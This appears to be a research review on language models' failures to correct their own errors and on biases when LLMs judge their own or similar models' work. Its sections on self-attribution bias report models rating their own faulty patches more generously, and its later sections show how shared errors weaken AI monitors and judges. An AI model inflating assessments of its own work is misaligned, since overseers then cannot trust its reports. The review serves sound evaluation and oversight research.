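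Tsui added "Wait" only where there was an error to correct. Someone using "Wait" in practice doesn't know where the errors are, and adding it might also lead a model to abandon correct answers.

### Doubt in the middle of an answer

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off using errors that models had made themselves. Four open models from 2024 solved maths problems step by step and stated their confidence, from 0% to 100%, after each step. Theron used only problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then located the first wrong step in each failed attempt.

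At that step, the four models' average confidence that they were still on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the errors in each of the other three models. Theron also calculated how often a model was less confident in a step at or after the first error than in a sound step at the same position in another solution or attempt. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 50.0% and 56.1%, with the highest score corresponding to a d' of only about 0.2.

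Theron next changed the confidence stated at the wrong step and let the models continue. The models' recovery rate was 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points higher when the stated confidence was 10% than when it was 95%. They could therefore often repair an error once the text signaled doubt about it. But when Theron gave correct steps the same low confidence, the share of problems the models solved fell by up to 22.8 percentage points.

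Suppose that adding doubt corrects 20 of every 100 answers that have gone wrong and spoils 20 of every 100 that are going well. Doubt would then help overall only if more than half of the doubted steps were wrong. In most solutions the great majority of steps are right, so adding doubt everywhere would do more harm than good. The models need to doubt the steps that are wrong, and their stated confidence did not identify those steps.

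That failure may partly lie in how the models report confidence, rather than in their ability to notice errors. A model that has learned to write "95%" after every step could have some internal sign of an error that doesn't affect the number it writes. Theron's results show that stated confidence is a poor guide to where these models went wrong, but they don't show whether another measure would do better.

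### Models that reason at length

Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models. One of them, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on 600,000 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, did slightly better on the school maths problems when the error was in its own turn (91.6%) than when it was in the user's (88.9%).

Qwen3-32B allows a closer comparison because the same model can answer with or without extended reasoning. When the error was in its own turn, its average accuracy was 4.5% without reasoning and 89.4% with it. Adding "Wait" with reasoning still off raised accuracy to 79.3%, so the model evidently had most of the ability it needed to correct the error even without the reasoning mode.

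Chen and colleagues found a less uniform pattern. DeepSeek-R1 explicitly rejected the wrong claim in all 57 trials, regardless of who seemed to have made it. Qwen3-30B, also with reasoning on, rejected it in 53.3% of cases when it audited its own notes and in 83.3% when the claim appeared as a memory entry. Reasoning at length usually helps, but it does not always remove the effect of how the claim is labelled.

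Recovery can also take a lot of computation. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes experiments that altered reasoning models' own chains of thought at fixed points and let the models resume. The results showed a trade-off between robustness and computation, and a change of style could impair recovery even without a factual error. Robustness also depended on model size in *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), by Aravindan and Kejriwal, where inserted arithmetic errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50% to 60% and larger models' accuracy by much less.

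No published study seems to have repeated Tsui's comparison on models released in 2026. The newest models Tsui tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, date from May 2025. One obstacle is that outsiders can't write the beginning of a reply for most commercial models. The nearest evidence from a 2026 model is about reviewing finished work. Song (2026) found in *Cross-Context Review* that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reliably review documents and code better in a fresh session than with a single review in the original session.

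The leading models now usually reason before they answer, so their blind spot may well be much smaller than 64.5%. But this is an inference from tests of older reasoning models on errors that researchers inserted.

### A proposed mathematical explanation

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (July 2026), Petrova and Vejsiu proposed a formal theory of why the blind spot occurs. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or shrinks as the model continues writing. Each step multiplies the disturbance by a matrix, and the product of these matrices, F, covers the whole passage.

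The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If F acts repeatedly on a disturbance, the disturbance eventually dies away when ρ is below 1 but can grow when ρ is above 1. The central theorem is that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1.

The theorem assumes that no step can magnify a disturbance without limit, that F has a single largest eigenvalue, and that the model's state at each word equals its state at the previous word plus some change. The last assumption does not describe the transformers behind these chat models. In a transformer, that kind of addition links successive layers for the same word, while information passes from one word to the next through a different mechanism, called attention.

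Even if the assumptions held, ρ would describe long-run behavior, but the model writes the passage only once. Suppose a disturbance has two parts, and F halves both but also adds ten times the original second part to the first. Then ρ is 0.5, so applying F repeatedly shrinks every disturbance toward zero eventually. But the first application turns a disturbance of (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as large.

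The larger gap in the proof is the step from an error's growth to its detection. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a model can't detect an error whose effect keeps growing, but can detect and revise one whose effect fades. Neither claim follows from the mathematics, which establishes only the standard result about when repeated multiplication makes a disturbance shrink. A growing effect might be easier to notice, and a model in which an error has left no trace has forgotten the error rather than corrected it.

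According to Petrova and Vejsiu, a user's error enters the text as fixed words, while a model's own error travels through its internal state. The proof also depends on this difference, but Tsui's experiment did not contain it, because Tsui wrote both errors into the text as fixed words.

A second theorem concerns words like "Wait". It gives each word a strength κ, between 0 and 1, and states that the word restores correction exactly when

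κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

Petrova and Vejsiu first derive that κ must be below this threshold, then conclude without a valid argument that it must be above. The threshold also falls to zero at ρ = 1 and is negative beyond that, which implies that any word should remove the blind spot in exactly the models that are supposed to have it. They acknowledge that the threshold is "vacuous" there. They use ρ = 0.95 to show that the theory accounts for the effect of "Wait", but their first theorem implies that there is no blind spot at that value.

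Their measurements seem to support the theory better, with ρ above 1 in two ordinary chat models and below 1 in two reasoning models. But the four models differ in training, so they could also differ in many quantities besides ρ. The reported figures are also inconsistent. The average blind spot without any intervention is 64.5% in one table, the same as Tsui's average for 14 models, but the four models' separate results in another table average about 36%.

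Another, simpler problem with the theory is that Petrova and Vejsiu assign each model a single ρ. This can't explain the blind spot, which is a difference in how a model responds to the same sentence in its own turn and in a user's. They would need a quantity that changes when the sentence moves between turns, as the activations did in Tsui's experiment.

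## Language models grading their own and others' finished work

After a coding agent writes a patch (a change to a program), developers often ask it whether the patch is correct. The agent might give a faulty patch a high rating for at least three reasons. It might rate any patch more kindly when the conversation presents the patch as its own, which is self-attribution bias. It might favour the patch because the style matches its own. Or it might not know enough to see the fault, in which case it would give the patch the same rating whoever had written it.

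Asking for the rating in a new conversation should remove self-attribution bias, but a model that lacks the relevant knowledge will still lack it there, so that problem needs a different remedy.

### The same patch in a new conversation

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the code-correctness test, a model received a real bug report with the relevant files and wrote a patch. The software project's tests then showed whether the patch worked. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that many of the patches would be plausible but faulty.

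The model also rated how likely the patch was to be correct, on a ten-point scale. In one format, the patch appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation, with no mention of who had written it. In another, it appeared in the model's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in the same reply. Models tended to give higher ratings when the patch was in their own turn, though the size of the effect varied between models.

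To measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones, the researchers used the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the ratings of both kinds of patch follow normal curves of equal width, d' is √2 × z(AUROC), which gives the last column here:

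| Where the patch appeared | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly, per 100 | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's turn, new conversation | 0.99 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Model's previous turn | 0.92 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Same turn as the rating | 0.89 | 11 | 1.7 |

These figures seem to describe one model, not the average of ten, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that model was Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.

Adding two points to every rating would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patches would stay in the same order. The lower AUROC therefore shows that the ratings became less informative as well as more generous. Most of the increase went to faulty patches. The model may have become worse at telling working patches from faulty ones, but the upper limit of the scale may also have contributed. A working patch rated 9 can gain only one point, while a faulty patch rated 5 can gain five. In either case, a developer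 who accepts every patch rated 8 or above would let more faulty ones through.

The same model judged the patches in all three formats, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference. The position of the patch doesn't fully explain it either. When the researchers put another model's patch in the judge's own turn, the ratings usually rose much less, and the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in the one comparison for which they report figures. The effect was strongest for patches the judge had just written, so Khullar and colleagues suggest that models somehow recognise their own work.

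When developers test a model that is meant to monitor itself, they often use a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. In this experiment, such a test would have made all three formats look equally good.

### Telling a model that the work is its own

In a related test on insecure code, Khullar and colleagues always presented the patch in a new conversation and varied only what they told the judge model about its author. A judge's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale, whether the researchers attributed the patch to the judge, to another model or to nobody.

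Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that such labels do matter. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The models then rated these selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. The researchers sometimes labelled a selection "your own selection" and sometimes attributed it to "another language model", regardless of which model had made it.

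All ten models gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own, which averaged about 4.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5 for selections labelled as another's. The actual source of a selection had no significant effect, but the researchers had chosen pairs that the judge rated about equally without labels.

The two results may not conflict. A difference of 0.4 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is about 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. Chae and colleagues collected 4,800 ratings, enough to detect an effect of a size that Khullar and colleagues could reasonably treat as minor compared with the one they found for conversation turns. A label may also affect the score more when a judge rates a story's ingredients, because no test can show that the rating is wrong.

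### Why reasoning helped in one experiment but not the other

Models that reason at length showed little or no self-correction blind spot in Tsui's experiments. But when Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating insecure code, more reasoning did not consistently reduce its self-attribution bias.

In Tsui's experiment, a model could end its turn after the error, but a reasoning model tends to keep going and may redo the calculation. When a user asks for a rating, every model has to respond, so reasoning can't help just by making the reply longer.

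The kind of judgement may matter too. A model that recalculates 5 × 16 gets 80, whatever it wrote before. But the danger of a piece of code can be a matter of degree, and a model can reason for a long time about why its patch is acceptable. Reasoning might be more useful for deciding whether a patch works, since the model could trace what the program does. The published comparison of reasoning budgets doesn't test this, because it covers only one model and the insecure code.

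### Starting afresh

The simplest remedy is to copy the finished work into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. This takes more computation, because the model has to process the code again instead of reusing its earlier results. It can also leave out useful information. If the user said earlier that the program must work offline, a judge given only the patch and the bug report has no way to detect that the patch breaks this requirement.

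That may be one reason Song found no reliable advantage in having Claude Opus 4.6 review documents and code in a fresh session. A sensible compromise would be to give the fresh session the user's requirements but not the model's explanation of why its patch meets them.

### Favouring a familiar style

Language models also judge competitions between models, comparing two answers that aren't labelled with the model that wrote them. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over others'. Without labels, a judge that shows self-preference must be responding to something in the text.

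Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models better at recognising their own summaries of news articles also favoured them more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that familiarity alone could explain this preference. They used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so its own answers usually have low perplexity. The models they studied rated low-perplexity texts higher than human judges did, whether or not the models had written those texts.

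Familiarity does not seem to be the whole explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the texts that each judge found least surprising. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, judges still scored 1.48 on programming problems, though only 1.03 on health questions. The score was 1.88 for programs that judges correctly recognised as their own. Recognition may not be the cause, since a judge may attribute an answer to itself because it rates that answer highly.

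### When the judge is right to prefer itself

A strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) allowed for this by using maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

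The researchers focused on pairs in which exactly one answer was right. On maths problems, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was the right one 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

These figures are compatible because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose its answer is right in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it prefers its own answer in all 96. If it also prefers its own answer in 86% of the other four, its preference for its own answer is justified about 96.5% of the time. A judge that always chose its own answer, without reading either, would score 96%. The reassuring figure is therefore almost no evidence of whether the judge can find its own errors.

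The 86% is also hard to interpret, because a model that got a problem wrong by misunderstanding the method will probably prefer the wrong answer no matter who gave it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues added the missing control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). For each problem the judge had got wrong, they found a wrong answer from another model and measured how often the judge preferred it to the right one. They counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge preferred its own wrong answer.

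In their version of the maths test, Qwen2.5-72B gave an average of 54.1% of its vote to its own wrong answers and about 34% to other models' wrong answers, a self-preference of 20 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B had an apparent self-preference of 30.6%, but it favoured other models' wrong answers slightly more than its own.

Across 37,448 comparisons, which included repetitions of four earlier studies, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. That average combines models that clearly prefer themselves with models that slightly prefer others, so it can hide strong self-preference in individual judges. On multiple-choice questions, for example, Llama-3.3-70B still had a self-preference of 23 points after the control. The Qwen2.5-72B result for maths is based on only 20 problems.

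The control reversed the result for GPT-4 on news summaries, the kind of task Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries about half the time, but chose other models' inferior summaries about 18 to 23 percentage points more often. This reversal depends on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were inferior.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned before deciding. Roytburg and colleagues found that this benefit was inconsistent once they subtracted the judges' preference for other models' wrong answers, and Qwen models sometimes favoured themselves more after reasoning. Reasoning may therefore help mainly by letting judges work out the right answer.

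### Work without a right answer

For open-ended answers, researchers need another measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had people rate 5,364 answers and summaries by nine models, and then had the same nine models rate them. They used a regression, a statistical model that in this case can be written roughly as

judge's rating = judge's leniency + slope × human rating + bonus for own work + bonus for own family

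where a family is a group of related models from one developer. The slope allows for judges whose ratings follow the human ones more or less closely. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own work a positive bonus, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other members of their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

The bonuses were small, around 0.02 for the two models with clear self-preference, when most average scores were between 0.9 and 1. A difference that small could still change which of two good models ranks higher. Some of the bonus may reflect qualities that the human raters missed, since the regression counts any difference they didn't notice as bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead used other models as the standard, though a panel of models can have preferences of its own. It found that both the style of the answers and the judge's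 later training affected self-preference.

Chae and colleagues removed differences in writing style by having every model choose its story ingredients from the same list of sentences. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When the selections were unlabeled, Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher than others' on the seven-point scale, but nearly all the other judges rated Kimi's selections highly too.

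The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two models that gave almost everything the same ratings. This suggests that current models have no general bias toward their own choices. It doesn't rule out a bias toward their own prose, because the judges didn't read any.

### Errors that models have in common

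In the tests that had right answers, most of the apparent self-preference was a failure to reject wrong answers from any source. A different judge will help with that only if it doesn't make the same errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

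Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers, such as 10 cents for the price of the ball, are more tempting than others. An error in the answer key would also make good models seem to share a mistake. But a judge that shares an error will miss it, whatever the cause.

More accurate models had more errors in common. Among the 71 models, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5 points. One reason may be that good models answer the easy questions correctly, so their remaining errors are on the misleading ones. Choosing the best available model from another company may therefore provide less independence than the change of company suggests.

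These shared errors affect grades. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark answers right or wrong without an answer key. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

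To measure similarity, Goel and colleagues compared how often two models agreed with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means no more agreement than the models' accuracies would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. The researchers call this "affinity bias", after interviewers' preference for candidates like themselves. But the same result can occur without any such preference, because a judge whose own answer is that the ball costs 10 cents will mark that answer as correct and give extra credit to every model that makes the same error.

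### Ten judges who count as three or four

Using several judges is a common way to get a more reliable verdict, but shared errors reduce the benefit. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. With n judges and an average correlation r, a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

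n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

which here is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, the figure they report. If further judges had the same average correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.21, or fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the researchers' comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

Changing the type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the two agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when they used more computation. Shared training could explain this, or the human raters may have followed conventions that nobody had explained to the judges.

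### Checking oneself, a relative or a stranger

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much checking improves the final answer. One model, the solver, keeps producing answers until another, the verifier, accepts one. The researchers calculated

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of the right answers. The gain then depends on how many wrong answers the verifier catches:

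| Wrong answers rejected | Accepted answers that are right | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87% | 27 |
| 50% | 73% | 13 |
| 20% | 63% | 3 |

The formula gives a limit that real systems may not reach. If a solver can never solve a problem, asking it again won't help, however good the verifier is. But when the researchers let solvers try up to ten times, the formula predicted fairly well which pairs of models would improve most.

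The study covered 37 open models and nine sets of problems. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking models in the same family, and most from checking models in other families. Across families, the gain was smaller when the verifier's own solutions were more like those of the model it checked, because it accepted more wrong answers.

Under the earlier model of a maker and a checker, the gain for two language models that are each right 84% of the time would be 12 percentage points if their errors were unrelated, 9 if the errors had a correlation of 0.4, and 5 if the correlation were 0.8.

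Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions, perhaps partly because they had already checked them while writing. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. If a model has already removed the errors it can find, another check will usually find little new, much like a person's fifth reading of their own memo.

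The advantage of checking other families may come partly from differences in the solvers' ability. When the strongest model in the study checks its own work, it looks for errors it could not avoid. Most of the solvers it checks in other families are weaker and leave more errors, including easy ones. A fairer comparison would give the same answers to two equally able verifiers, one from the solver's family and one from another.

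Checking also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with questions that depend on remembering facts. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated numbers, even if they couldn't have solved it. But someone who doesn't know a country's capital usually can't tell whether another person has named the right one.

### Does a model know when it is wrong?

Using a different judge would have a drawback if a model knew something about its own errors that no other model could know. People sometimes have such knowledge, as when someone who wanted coffee realizes they have made tea.

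In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked about as well. The similar scores may therefore mean only that neither model had learned much, rather than that Llama had no special insight into its own answers.

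When the models were also shown the answers, Qwen judged both its own answers and Llama's better than Llama did. Qwen also scored higher on the same kind of test, with 83.5% correct compared with Llama's 78.3%. A judge's ability to answer the questions correctly therefore mattered more than whether it had written the answer. This limits the advice to use a different judge, since a weaker model may catch fewer mistakes than the original, even if it makes different errors.

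In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models hold special knowledge about their own correctness. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activations or another model's. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, which does not reward always predicting success. Across all questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness little or no better than another model's did.

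But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a classifier could predict one model's success by predicting the other's. When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics.

The difference between subjects makes sense if the signal reflects whether the model has retrieved a fact. Two models may have memorised different facts, and only a model's own activations would show directly which ones it can recall. In mathematics, a model can be confident in a wrong step, so its activations may contain no sign of the error.

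The advantage is small, and it comes from classifiers that read the model's activations before it had written an answer. Ashuach and colleagues did not test whether a model uses this information when asked to grade its finished work. In a related test, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no special access when models predicted their own behaviour. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict the other's responses as well as the other learned to predict its own.
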